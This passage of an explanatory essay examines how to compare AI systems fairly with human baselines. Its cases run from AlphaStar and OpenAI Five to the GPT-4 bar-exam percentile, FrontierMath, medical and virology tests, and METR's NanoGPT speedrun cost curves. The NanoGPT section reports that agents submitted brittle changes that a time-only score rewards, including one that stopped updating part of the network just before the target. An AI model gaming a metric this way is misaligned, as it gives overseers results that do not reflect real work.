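Under these conditions AlphaStar was very good but no longer clearly better than professionals. Its ratings were 6,275 as Protoss, 6,048 as Terran and 5,835 as Zerg, while TLO's was about 6,334. In this rating system, the higher-rated player's chance of winning is Φ(d / 568), where d is the difference in rating and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. TLO would therefore have had a 54% chance of beating the Protoss version and an 81% chance of beating the Zerg version. These results are consistent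 with speed and sight having helped AlphaStar in December, but they don't prove it, because the later version also had to play on more maps and against all three races.

Vinyals and colleagues tested some of the conditions one at a time. The camera and a tighter limit on actions each lowered AlphaStar's performance. Surprisingly, a looser limit lowered it too, possibly because the program then spent its training refining small manoeuvres instead of learning varied strategies.

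TLO judged the new limits "very fair" and said that AlphaStar's control was excellent without feeling superhuman. His opinion carries weight because he had played against the earlier version, but he had also advised DeepMind on the limits and was an author of the paper. Madan (2020), in *Considerations for Comparing Video Game AI Agents with Humans*, was less satisfied, noting that the later AlphaStar could still click on objects at the edge of the screen when only a few of their pixels were showing.

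### OpenAI Five and a smaller game

Dota 2 is a game between two teams of five, in which each player controls a character called a hero. OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, controlled each hero with a copy of the same neural network. In 2018 it beat a team of strong semi-professionals and then lost to professionals at the year's biggest tournament. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the version that beat the world champions, OG, two games to none in April 2019.

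Each time it acted, OpenAI Five received about 16,000 values that described the visible part of the game, rather than an image of the screen. Berner and colleagues chose this method because they wanted to study strategy rather than vision, and because drawing every frame would have multiplied the computation needed for training. They took care to include only information that a person could also obtain, but the program received all of it at once, while a person has to click on one unit after another to get it. They did not believe that this difference gave a significant advantage. Critics of the 2018 version disagreed, and the magazine Motherboard called its interface "basically cheating", since tournaments had disqualified people for using programmable mice.

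The final version of OpenAI Five reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. Berner and colleagues compare this with a typical human visual reaction time of about 250 milliseconds, but acknowledge that they found little reliable data on professionals. OpenAI Five's reaction time did not depend on what was happening in the game, whereas a person in a crowded fight may be looking elsewhere and react later. The AI researcher Mike Cook, whom Canaan and colleagues cite, noticed that the 2018 version interrupted spells in a way that seemed impossible for people, even though its nominal reaction time of 200 milliseconds was close to theirs.

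*Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program for the fighting game Blade & Soul. Its developers added an average delay of 230 milliseconds to match the average reaction time of professionals at that game. They also gave both sides the same type of character and the same skills. Against professionals, an aggressive version of the program won 11 of 12 games, a balanced version won 5 of 12 and a defensive version won 5 of 10. These samples are small, but they suggest that the program's style of play mattered a great deal once reaction times were similar.

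OpenAI also restricted the game. Players normally choose from 117 heroes, but OpenAI Five supported only 17, and the organisers removed items that let a player control several units at once. These restrictions applied to both teams but did not affect them equally. OG's players had built their skill on the full game, and much of what they knew about the other 100 heroes was useless in this match. Justesen, Debus and Risi concluded in 2019 that AI had not yet mastered Dota 2 or StarCraft II, because it had beaten top professionals only in restricted versions of the games and in limited forms of competition. The later AlphaStar did play the full game, but its ratings show that it did not surpass the best professionals.

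### Is speed part of the skill?

One argument for letting a StarCraft program use whatever speed it has is that tournaments don't slow down the fastest human players. Professionals train for years to act quickly and accurately, and spectators admire them for it. Vinyals and colleagues reply that the game's designers had human limits in mind, and that removing those limits changes the nature of the game. Korzekwa and Madan object that everyone already knows computers are fast, so a win through speed is weak evidence that a program makes better decisions.

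These positions conflict less once the claim is clear. If the claim is that a program can win at StarCraft, speed is a fair advantage, as it is between two people, and the report only has to state how the program saw the game and sent its commands. If the claim is that the program has a better strategy, its speed and accuracy must not exceed what people can manage.

Wins alone cannot settle the claim about strategy, because a strategy that works for a very precise player can be a bad choice for everybody else. In the December games, AlphaStar attacked with large groups of Stalkers, units that can teleport over short distances. It let those at the front take damage, then moved each one to the back just before it died. People already knew this trick but couldn't perform it as precisely, so an army that depends on it may suit AlphaStar but not MaNa.

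Most designers even out speed by slowing the machine down. Madan proposes helping the person instead, through tool-assisted play, in which someone slows the game and times each button press to the exact frame. In the Atari game Seaquest, the record for ordinary play was 276,510 points when Madan wrote, while people with such tools had reached the maximum of 999,999. Slowing the game also gives the person more time to think, so a tool-assisted player who beats a program may have had better ideas or just more time to find them. The method suits old single-player games best. In a two-player game, the program would have to wait as well.

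Madan does not think experience needs matching. Each AlphaStar agent had played for up to 200 years of game time, but people start with brains shaped by evolution, and he sees no direct way to compare the two. He cares about how well each side makes decisions at the time of the test. That is reasonable for a claim about playing strength, but if the claim were about how quickly a program learns, the 200 years would be the most important figure in the comparison.

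### Opponents who have no time to adapt

In their eleven games, TLO and MaNa met eleven different AlphaStar agents, so what they learned about one agent's habits might not apply to the next. Human professionals study their rivals for weeks, but a program that changes after every game never faces an opponent who has studied it that way.

A short match can easily fail to reveal a serious weakness. If a program always loses to one odd strategy that opponents try in one game out of a thousand, the strategy has about a 0.5% chance of coming up in a five-game match. In 7,000 games it is almost certain to come up, and other players can then copy it. A win rate against opponents who don't know about the weakness is therefore weak evidence of how the program would do against those who do.

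OpenAI tested whether players could find a weakness in OpenAI Five by opening it to the public for four days. It played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. That figure counts 3,140 abandoned games as wins, because people often left when they were losing. Without those games, the win rate is still 99.0%. Only 29 teams beat the program, but they won 42 games between them, so at least one team won more than once. These games are much better evidence than the two against OG, although four days gave players little time to find a weakness and tell others about it.

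DeepMind kept AlphaStar anonymous in its online test so that people would play normally against it. This made its rating more accurate but gave opponents little chance to prepare. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test did not directly measure how easily people could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play.

The clearest case comes from Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016, and KataGo, a later program, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat KataGo, and these programs won more than 97% of their games against it. They won by getting KataGo to make serious blunders, not by playing Go well. The attack also worked on other very strong Go programs without further training, and human experts could learn it and win consistently without a computer's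 help. The weakness remained even in versions of KataGo that had trained against the attack.

The attacks on KataGo were a lopsided contest of Go skill, because the attackers could practise against KataGo while it could not adapt to them during a game. KataGo is still the stronger player against anyone who plays normally. But a lopsided test is the right one for the claim that a program plays reliably against people who want it to fail. The test's designer should give opponents a fixed version of the program to practise against, recordings of its past games and a reward for beating it.

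## Choosing the people and deciding what help they may use

A designer who wants a strong human opponent in chess or StarCraft can look up the ratings and invite a professional. Diagnosing rare diseases and finding out why a laboratory experiment failed have no such ranking, so the designer has to decide what kind of people to compare with the AI system, find some who are willing, and set the rules they work under. Each of these decisions can change the human score by more than the difference between the human and AI scores.

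### Which people to compare with

When OpenAI launched its language model GPT-4 in March 2023, the model's score on the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers, attracted particular attention. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the score as 298 out of 400 and puts it at about the 90th percentile, meaning that GPT-4 did better than about 90% of the people who took the exam.

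A percentile depends on whose scores are used for comparison. The organisation that writes the bar exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI did not cite a source for the percentile it reported for GPT-4. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a close match in charts that Illinois used to publish for its own, similar exam. On the February 2019 chart, a score of 300 is at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the February exam are retaking it after failing in July. For example, 426 of the 710 candidates in Illinois in February 2021 were repeating the exam. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

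July candidates include some repeaters too, so Martínez estimated how first-time candidates score. He used their published average and assumed that scores follow a normal distribution, which put GPT-4 at the 62nd percentile. He then removed everyone who scored below 270, the most common pass mark. About 31% of first-time candidates fall below it, so among those who passed, GPT-4 did better than

(62 − 31) / (100 − 31) ≈ 45%.

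His abstract gives the 48th percentile instead, but his own tables show that figure for a score of 300.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is 298 in every row. That is above the pass mark, so no percentile is needed to show that it could pass the exam. A claim that it did better than a typical candidate should be based on a comparison with first-time candidates, and a comparison with qualified lawyers should include only people who passed. February candidates are not a suitable comparison group for any of these claims.

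The essay scores are also questionable because the lawyers who graded GPT-4's essays compared them with good answers from Maryland, without the official marking guide or the training that bar examiners receive. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice result, but it depended on the prompt. Adding worked examples to a bare prompt raised GPT-4's score from 71% to almost 80%, and its percentile among those who passed from the 48th to the 82nd. He adds that people sit the exam without books, while a model trained on a huge amount of text in effect has them available. GPT-4 is several generations old, so these figures don't describe what current models can do in law.

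### Using the whole world as the comparison group

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, propose using the same comparison group every time, namely the population of the world. They want to replace convenient samples such as students, colleagues and online workers, whose weaknesses an earlier review of human baselines had documented. Nobody can test the whole world, so they estimate how it would do in four steps:

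1. They collect questions from tests with published human results. These include TIMSS, an international test of school mathematics and science, and ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles.
2. A language model rates how much each question demands of 18 abilities and kinds of knowledge, on a scale that starts at 0.
3. A language model receives the question, a description of the people who took the test and the share who answered correctly. From these it estimates p, the share of the world's population that would answer correctly.
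4. They convert p into a level of difficulty, L = −log_B(p). With the base B set to 10, one person in 10 can answer a question at level 1, and one in 100 can answer a question at level 2.

A score on such a scale would mean the same thing on every test. For example, an AI system that could usually answer level-2 reasoning questions could do what about one person in 100 can do.

The third step is the weakest. Romero and colleagues tested it on a smaller scale by giving language models the results of a subgroup, such as younger participants, and asking them to predict the results of everyone who took the test. On ICAR, the predictions were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points, while the unadjusted subgroup results differed from the full results by about 7. On TIMSS, the adjustment seems to have made the results less accurate, since the predictions had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with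 the true results, compared with 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup results. TIMSS covers many countries, so it is the better guide to how well the method would work for the whole world. Romero and colleagues expect better models and data to improve the predictions.

The ratings in the second step also need improvement. If the scale were right, each extra level would divide the share of people who succeed by ten. The estimated factor was about 32 for volume of material, about 5 for knowledge and about 1 for comprehension, so questions with higher comprehension ratings were hardly more difficult for people.

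Even a perfect scale would not suit every claim. Very few people can diagnose a rare disease, so a hospital learns little from hearing that a system does it better than almost everyone. The hospital needs to know where doctors fall on the scale, which requires testing doctors.

### Recruitment, numbers and pay

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics questions from the research group Epoch AI. In 2025, the group held a contest at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) to find out how well people do on the set. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that about forty people took part, in eight teams of four or five. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could search the internet and write code, but could not use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team.

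To be eligible, people had to show exceptional ability, for instance with a PhD or a strong record in mathematics competitions. Most came from the Boston area, and about half of a typical team were undergraduates. No team had a specialist in all four of the contest's advanced fields. Epoch AI partly made up for this by choosing sixteen questions to suit the specialists who were coming and seven that a good undergraduate could attempt. It favoured the people on purpose because it wanted to compare reasoning and already considered AI far ahead in breadth of knowledge. It also dropped a question that one of the participants turned out to have written.

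The winning teams received $1,000, $800 and $400, and other participants received $150. Prizes motivate people to try hard, but they also affect what people focus on. Teams earned two points for an advanced question, one for a general question, and an extra point for each field in which they solved at least one question. Epoch AI reported the share of questions solved, which differs slightly from the score the teams were trying to maximize.

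In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) paid most of the people who did their written tasks an hourly wage with no bonus for good results. They argue that this left little reason to cheat, but it presumably also left less reason to keep going on a hard question.

The number of people determines how precise the human score is. If individual scores typically differ from the average by 15 percentage points, the standard error of the average is 7.5 points with four people and 2.5 points with 36. More people cannot make up for too few questions, though. With 23 questions, each one is worth more than 4 percentage points.

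### Best, median, average or pooled

The contest produced several human scores from the same set of answers.

| Contestant | Share of the 23 questions solved |
|---|---|
| Average team | 19% |
| Range of most teams | 13% to 26% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini, one attempt | 22% |
| All eight teams pooled | 35% |

The model beat the average team by about half a question, lost to the strongest teams, and scored clearly below the pooled score, which counts a question as solved if at least one team solved it. Someone could therefore have reported the contest as either a win or a loss for AI.

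The average is the right figure for predicting how a participant picked at random will score. The median, or middle score, is better for judging whether AI beats a typical person, because a few extreme scores barely affect it. If four people score 10% and a fifth scores 60%, the average is 20% and the median is 10%. A system that scores 15% does better than four of the five people but is still below the average.

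To call a system superhuman, a designer has to compare it with the best people available. The best score in a sample is partly luck and tends to rise as the sample grows, so a careful designer retests the top performers on a second set of questions.

The pooled score of 35% counts every question that at least one of the eight teams solved. No single team could have achieved it, and even all eight together would have needed a way to tell which of their conflicting answers was right. It also gives people eight tries to the model's one. Epoch AI therefore put human performance in the contest at around 20 to 30%, between the teams' average of 19% and the pooled score. If each team had had an independent 19% chance on every question, the eight together would have solved about 81%. They solved only 35%, so they must have solved largely the same questions, and more teams of the same kind might not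 have added much.

The contest had a larger share of research-level questions than the full benchmark. When Epoch AI adjusted for this, the average team's score rose to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. The same adjustment predicted 37% for o4-mini, which had scored 19% on the full benchmark, so Epoch AI doubted the method.

Models have since passed all of these figures. Benjamin Todd reports in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) that they reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. People might do much better than 52% if they had weeks instead of an afternoon, but nobody has run that contest.

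A developer with many human scores to choose from can easily pick a flattering one. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks evaluators to justify summarising the people's results with anything other than the mean or the measure they used for the model.

### Instructions and practice

People in psychology experiments usually receive an explanation and some practice rounds before the test begins. If evaluators copy only the test questions into a prompt, the model gets neither. This happened in the dispute over nested sentences, until Lampinen added examples to the prompts. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did well even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had been given.

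Giving a model the same practice as people does not always help it. *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?* (2024) uses a memory test in which letters appear one at a time, and the contestant says whether each matches the letter two or three places earlier. The experimenters gave models short practice rounds with feedback, as people would get, and started the test once a model had answered correctly twice in a row. One small model never managed this in ten attempts. With practice, another model improved at looking two letters back but got worse at three. These models are old, but the result shows why a designer should try several kinds of preparation. A practice round that helps a person may explain the task poorly to a model, and worked examples might suit it better.

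People can also be the ones with less practice. Those using an interface for the first time may spend much of a short test learning how it works, so a designer should let them try it on questions that don't count.

### Reference works and colleagues

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani et al., 2025), a Microsoft study, compared doctors with AI on difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each doctor or AI system read two or three sentences about a patient, asked questions, ordered tests and then gave a final diagnosis. A separate language model had the case file and revealed only the information they requested. Microsoft's system diagnosed 85.5% of cases correctly. The 21 doctors averaged 19.9%, and the best of them reached 41%.

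Much of this comparison was well matched. Doctors and AI systems started with the same information and requested more in the same way, and the doctors had no limit on time or tests. The AI systems were tested on all 304 cases and the doctors on only the newest 56, but this did not inflate the AI systems' lead, because they tended to do better on those 56. The system's larger spending on tests doesn't explain the lead either, because a cheaper configuration was right in 79.9% of cases while spending about $2,400 per case on tests and visits, less than the doctors' $2,963.

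The doctors were at a disadvantage in other ways. All of them were generalists, 17 in primary care and four in hospitals, who would normally refer many such patients to a specialist. They could not consult colleagues, search engines or any other outside source. Nori and colleagues explain that they blocked searches because the cases are online, so a search might have found the answer, and because some search engines show AI summaries. Those are good reasons to block the open internet, but an offline library of textbooks and treatment guidelines would have given the doctors their usual references without the answers.

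The doctors also spent an average of only 11.8 minutes on each case. They had no time limit, but they were told to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry.

Microsoft's system, by contrast, imitated a team by having one language model play five doctors with different jobs, such as proposing diagnoses, choosing tests and looking for contrary evidence. The configuration that scored 85.5% ran several of these panels and combined their conclusions. OpenAI's o3 model scored 78.6% with a simple prompt and no panel, so the imitation of teamwork was not the main reason for the gap.

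The top-scoring doctor, at 41%, was probably better than the others, but that score may well overstate by how much. Each doctor completed 36 cases on average. If all 21 had been equally good, with a 20% chance of getting each case right, the luckiest would still have scored about 33%.

The study is strong evidence that, on unusual cases, the system beats a generalist working alone and from memory. It does not show how the system would compare with generalists and specialists working together in a hospital, and Nori and colleagues ask which comparison is the right one. Every patient in the cases was seriously ill, so the study could not measure how often the system diagnoses disease in healthy people.

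The Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, gave people a better chance. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* that it gave each virologist only questions in areas they had named as their specialties. According to Zhang and colleagues, the experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use any resource except language models and their own colleagues.

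The virologists averaged 22.1%, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. SecureBio also compared o3 with each virologist on only the questions that person had answered, and o3 beat 94% of them. The date at which AI overtook people also depends on which people it is compared with. The first model to beat the median virologist came out in February 2024, more than a year before o3, but a few virologists still did better than o3.

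Because the choice of questions favoured the people, o3's lead is more convincing than it would have been on a random selection. If o3 had lost, it would have been unclear whether virologists were better in general or only in their own specialties. SecureBio also made the comparison fairer by using scores on identical questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives recent models scores of 48.3% to 61% on the related Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, all above the expert reference. On that test, the experts answered questions chosen for each person while the models answered the full set, so the questions may have differed in difficulty.

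The strict format helps explain why experts scored only 22%. Contestants had to pick out every correct statement from a list of four to ten, so a random guess would succeed about one time in sixteen at best. The official answers also reflect a consensus among several virologists. SecureBio suggests that models do well because their training text contains that consensus, which an individual virologist may not share on every point.

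The ban on consulting colleagues is important because it limits what the comparison can show. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that researchers who were stuck would ask several colleagues for advice. A single expert is the right comparison for a claim that AI can stand in for the expert a beginner would ask, but a claim that AI gives better advice than a whole laboratory would require a test against a group of virologists who could talk to each other.

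### Should the people have AI tools?

In all the human baselines described so far, participants were not allowed to use AI. A ban makes the result show what people can do by themselves, but it is getting harder to enforce. Zhang and colleagues had to tell participants without AI access to use a search page that leaves out Google's AI summaries, and they could not rule out that someone used a model elsewhere.

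Banning AI also affects who takes part. In a study that began in August 2025, METR paid software developers to work on their own projects and decided at random which tasks they could do with AI. METR (2026) reported in February that more developers than before refused to join because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who joined said they had held back some tasks for the same reason, and one completed none of the tasks that METR had assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Anyone who recruits programmers for a baseline without AI now faces the same difficulty. The volunteers may be unusual, and they may be out of practice at working without AI.

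In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests whether an AI system can build other AI agents for business tasks, people could instead use an AI coding assistant, Claude Code with the model Claude Opus 4.8. Two people attempted each task, with a flexible limit of four hours. The AI system did worse than the stronger of the two on most tasks, although neither side was consistently ahead. This result is useful to a company that already gives its programmers such tools, because it suggests that a skilled person with an assistant could still do better than the AI system alone. It does not show how well a person would have done without the assistant.

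When people are allowed to use AI tools, their score depends partly on how well they use them. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices with access to models. A researcher who helped run a trial of laboratory work, writing for METR, notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image to the AI, although this might have helped them find mistakes. A person can also simply pass on the AI's answer, and the comparison is then between two AI systems.

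A comparison can allow AI help with only part of the task. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at designing experiments, let its experts use an AI model to write their code but required them to plan and interpret the experiments themselves. This approach suits a claim about one part of a job, as long as the study's designer can separate that part from the rest.

If the claim is that AI exceeds human ability, the people should work without AI. If the claim is that AI can replace people in their jobs, they should have whatever they normally use at work, which varies by profession and changes quickly. When SecureBio asked some of its virologists whether they used language models in their work, all said no, so the test's ban on using them matched their ordinary practice at the time. The same ban would not match how many programmers work in 2026. A test designer with enough money should test one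 group with AI and another without, since the difference between them also shows how much of the first group's score comes from the tools. The report should name the exact model people used, because a newer one could raise the human score within months.

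## Matching time, computing power and money

After choosing the people and their tools, a designer has to decide how long each side may work and how much it may spend. Giving both sides the same number of hours works badly when comparing a person with a model, though it is reasonable when comparing two people, who read, type and rest at broadly similar rates.

### What an hour buys

How much a model does in an hour depends on the computers it runs on. A model that produces 50 tokens a second writes 180,000 tokens in an hour. On a service half as fast it writes 90,000, although its abilities are the same. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact working times for agents because they vary so much with the provider and the setup. It reports only that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks the agents complete. Agents write code faster,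 look up less and often need only one draft.

An agent can also run around the clock, so over five calendar days an engineer might work 40 hours and an agent 120. The agent's developer can get more work out of those days by adding hardware. When METR let agents run experiments in parallel on several machines instead of one, it noticed that the agents spent less time waiting and used up their token budget roughly twice as fast.

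An experiment that trains a small model for an hour on a particular chip takes an hour whether a person or an agent requested it. A designer can therefore match machine time exactly, but thinking time only loosely. Measuring in money puts wages, tokens and machine time into one unit, but someone still has to decide which costs to count and what an hour of a person's work is worth.

### One pair of curves, four headlines

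Whichever unit the designer picks, a single budget allows a comparison at only one point. A score curve plots performance across a range of budgets. In its review of ways to score agents, METR writes s_A(x) for the agent's score after using x, and s_H(x) for the human's, where x can be money, tokens or time as long as both sides use the same unit. The curve can also be read in reverse to find the smallest amount needed to reach a particular score.

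In an invented example, an agent and an engineer each try to improve a program and earn points for the improvement, with no upper limit. With x in dollars, their curves are

s_A(x) = 60(1 − e^(−x/500)) and s_H(x) = 0.02x.

The agent gains points quickly at first, then more slowly as its score approaches 60. The engineer costs $100 an hour and earns two points an hour until the money runs out. METR's review describes several ways to reduce such curves to one number.

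| Metric | What it measures | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | How well each side does with the same money | At $1,000, the agent scores 52 and the engineer 20 |
| Spending at fixed score | What a given result costs | A score of 30 costs $347 with the agent and $1,500 with the engineer |
| Time horizon | How long a person would need to match the agent's result | The agent's $1,000 result would take the engineer 26 hours |
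| Expenditure horizon | The budget up to which the agent does at least as well | About $2,990 |
| Cost saving | The most money the agent can save before a person takes over | About $1,600 |

The cost saving needs a short calculation. The engineer needs $50 for each point, so an agent that has spent x dollars has produced work that would have cost 50 × s_A(x) dollars. The saving is

50 × s_A(x) − x = 3,000(1 − e^(−x/500)) − x.

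The saving from using the agent is largest when the next dollar would add the same number of points whether spent on the agent or the engineer. This happens at x = 500 × ln 6, or about $896, when the agent has 50 points. The engineer would have charged $2,500 for those points, so the saving is about $1,604. A sensible manager would then switch to the engineer, even though the agent's total stays ahead until spending reaches nearly $3,000. This assumes that the engineer can build on the agent's work as easily as on the original program.

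These two curves would support four very different headlines:

- AI scores more than twice as high as an engineer on the same budget.
- AI does the same work for less than a quarter of the price.
- AI matches an engineer on budgets of up to almost $3,000.
- An engineer reaches a level that AI cannot reach at any price.

The fourth claim is true because the agent's score approaches 60 but never reaches it, while the engineer reaches 60 for $3,000. All four claims are accurate, but they matter to different people. The first matters to someone with $1,000 to spend, while someone who needs 70 points has to hire the engineer.

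A comparison's designer can change the size of the agent's cost advantage by choosing a different target score. The engineer costs 4.3 times as much as the agent for a score of 30, 2.8 times as much for 50, and 1.4 times as much for 59. The agent is cheaper at all three scores, so a report that gave only the first ratio would be correct about which costs less, but it would mislead a company that needs the best possible result.

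If an agent's score levels off early as its budget grows, a single score is enough to describe the agent alone. In the example, the agent scores 59 after $2,000 and almost 60 after $4,000, so the exact budget hardly matters. The budget still matters when comparing the agent with the engineer, whose score doubles over the same range. Measuring progress only by falling costs can also miss some of it. McFadyen and colleagues found in their study of token budgets that newer models improve mainly by solving more tasks more reliably, and less by using fewer tokens. Comparing prices at a fixed score cannot show that a new model reaches scores that earlier models could not.

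The expenditure horizon exists only if the curves of score against budget for people and the agent cross. If the agent beats people at every budget, they don't cross, and METR suggests comparing what each side pays for the same score instead.

### RE-Bench, where the leader changed with the clock

In RE-Bench (2024), a set of seven machine learning research tasks, the ranking of AI agents and human experts reversed as they were given more time. Hjalmar Wijk, Tao Lin and colleagues at METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts and compared them with agents built on the models of the time. With two hours for each task, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent.

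The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts, so the last result depended on the number of tries as well as the time. It doesn't show what one expert would have done in 32 continuous hours. But the lead clearly changed between two and eight hours, and METR points to the same pattern in PaperBench (2025), which tests whether agents can reproduce published AI research.

Those agents are now far out of date. By October 2026, the best model was ahead of human experts in *TasteVal*, whose research tasks allow 40 hours of processor time. RE-Bench still shows how much the result of a comparison can depend on the time budget. It would have reported a large AI lead if everyone had been stopped after two hours, and a large human lead if only the longest budget had been measured.

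### Pricing both sides in the NanoGPT speedrun

In July 2026, METR tried to plot both curves in dollars, using a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100s, which are graphics processors made for AI. Between May 2024 and April 2026, they cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

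To estimate the human curve, METR interviewed two prolific contestants about six of their improvements. They recalled spending about 140 hours on the six, which together cut training time by 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours for each 1%. METR also used a language model to estimate the effort behind every record from its code and discussion, which gave 10 hours for each 1%. For the six improvements from the interviews, the model's estimates were lower than the contestants', so METR multiplied the model's estimates by 1.58 to match. METR settled on 16 hours for each 1%, which comes to $2,400 at $150 an hour, and rounded this to $2,500.

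For the agents' curves, METR started six models from a record set in March 2026, when training took about 86 seconds. Each run could cost up to $10,000 over five days, including tokens and the use of 32 graphics processors. Training times vary by chance, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions will find some that look faster but aren't. METR therefore reran each promising solution at least 40 times. This removed all the apparent progress of the two oldest models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and left them with an expenditure horizon of $0. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest and sped up training by about 1.5%.

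Even if an agent is better value than a person for the first $3,000, a company that runs it again may not gain as much the second time. METR explains this by comparing the work to picking apples. Agents pick all the fruit they can reach, which leaves none for a second agent of the same kind. People work more slowly but can reach higher. The agents' behaviour fits this account. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of its solution, most of them small changes to a few settings.

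The human side of the comparison is much less certain than the agents' side. METR counted the cost of the agents' experiments, which made up most of the agents' total cost, but left out the cost of the people's experiments. This omission matters little, because the two contestants each spent about $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across some 25 records between them. That is around $300 a record, compared with about $3,600 for labour.

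Uncounted thinking time is a bigger problem. One contestant estimated that he had spent about another 500 hours over the year thinking and chatting about ideas. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours METR counted per improvement. Including it would roughly double the cost of human progress. METR says its figure is probably too low for this reason, and because some improvements drew on published research that somebody else had paid for.

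It also tested how much the assumption matters.

| Assumed human cost of a 1% gain | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

If human work costs two and a half times less than METR assumed, the horizon of Opus 4.8 shrinks to less than a twentieth of its original length and falls below that of GPT-5.5. If human work costs four times more, both horizons grow about fourfold. The horizons in dollars are so sensitive to this price that they are weak evidence about when to hire a person. The finding that newer models made real progress and the two oldest made none is much stronger, because it doesn't depend on the price of human work.

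The scoring method also affects the result. The contest's maintainer reviewed the changes made by the two best models and would have accepted changes worth about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected others as brittle, including one that stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target accuracy. A score based only on training time rewards such tricks, and a person who wanted a contribution accepted would have avoided them. On the other hand, the starting record already contained some improvements by AI, which left the agents fewer easy gains to find.

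METR thinks its harness wasted money because the agents had constant access to so many processors and ran too many experiments. A cheaper harness would have moved the agents' curves to the left, but METR thinks it would not have changed the horizons much, because the curves were already nearly flat where they met the human line and the agents lacked good ideas by then.

These results are for models from mid-2026. In November, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 substantially better than the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. METR based this judgment mainly on Mythos 5.2's strong performance on a limited-budget version of the NanoGPT task and on information from Anthropic, the model's developer.

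### TasteVal and the same number of GPU hours

An AI company with plenty of money may still be short of processors and want to know who makes the best use of them. *TasteVal*, published in October 2026, answers that question by measuring experimental taste, the ability to choose useful experiments and draw the right conclusions from them.

The person or model being tested, called the Researcher, only described each experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the results, without knowing whether the Researcher was human. There were eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model. Twenty-four experts took part, with at least two on each task. Each of the 20 models tried every task six times, except for two models that refused one of the tasks. Every attempt was given one H100 GPU, 40 hours of computing time on it and 120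 hours of elapsed time.

The main result is a compute multiplier. It is the spending-at-fixed-score metric with hours on the graphics processor (GPU hours) in place of dollars:

compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs ÷ GPU hours the model needs.

Since two attempts rarely end with the same score, *TasteVal* compares how long each took to reach the weaker one's final score. If the expert finishes on a score that the model had already reached after 20 of its 40 hours, the multiplier is 40 ÷ 20 = 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half as much processor time as the experts to reach the same results.

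The whole interval is above 1, which supports the claim that the model beat this group of experts on tasks of this kind. The interval is wide because there were only eight tasks and the multipliers often differed enormously between tasks. *TasteVal* expresses more confidence in the trend across models than in any single model's figure.

The two sides had the same processor, the same limits on machine time and calendar time, the same programmer and the same feedback on their scores. Other conditions differed:

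| Condition | Experts | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Score used | The best attempt on each task | An average over all six attempts |
| Thinking | Limited by a person's working hours | As many tokens as the model could write in 120 hours |
| Preparation | Paid reading on the subject for 4 to 16 hours | None beyond the model's training |
| Average cost of an attempt | $9,123 | $282 for Opus 5.5 |

The first difference favours people. With 24 experts and eight tasks, the best human score on a task is typically the best of three. If three people are equally good and their results vary by chance, the best result will on average be about 0.85 standard deviations above their common level. Opus 5.5 therefore had to beat a score that a typical expert would not reach. This makes its lead more convincing, but it also means the multiplier doesn't measure how the model compares with a typical expert.

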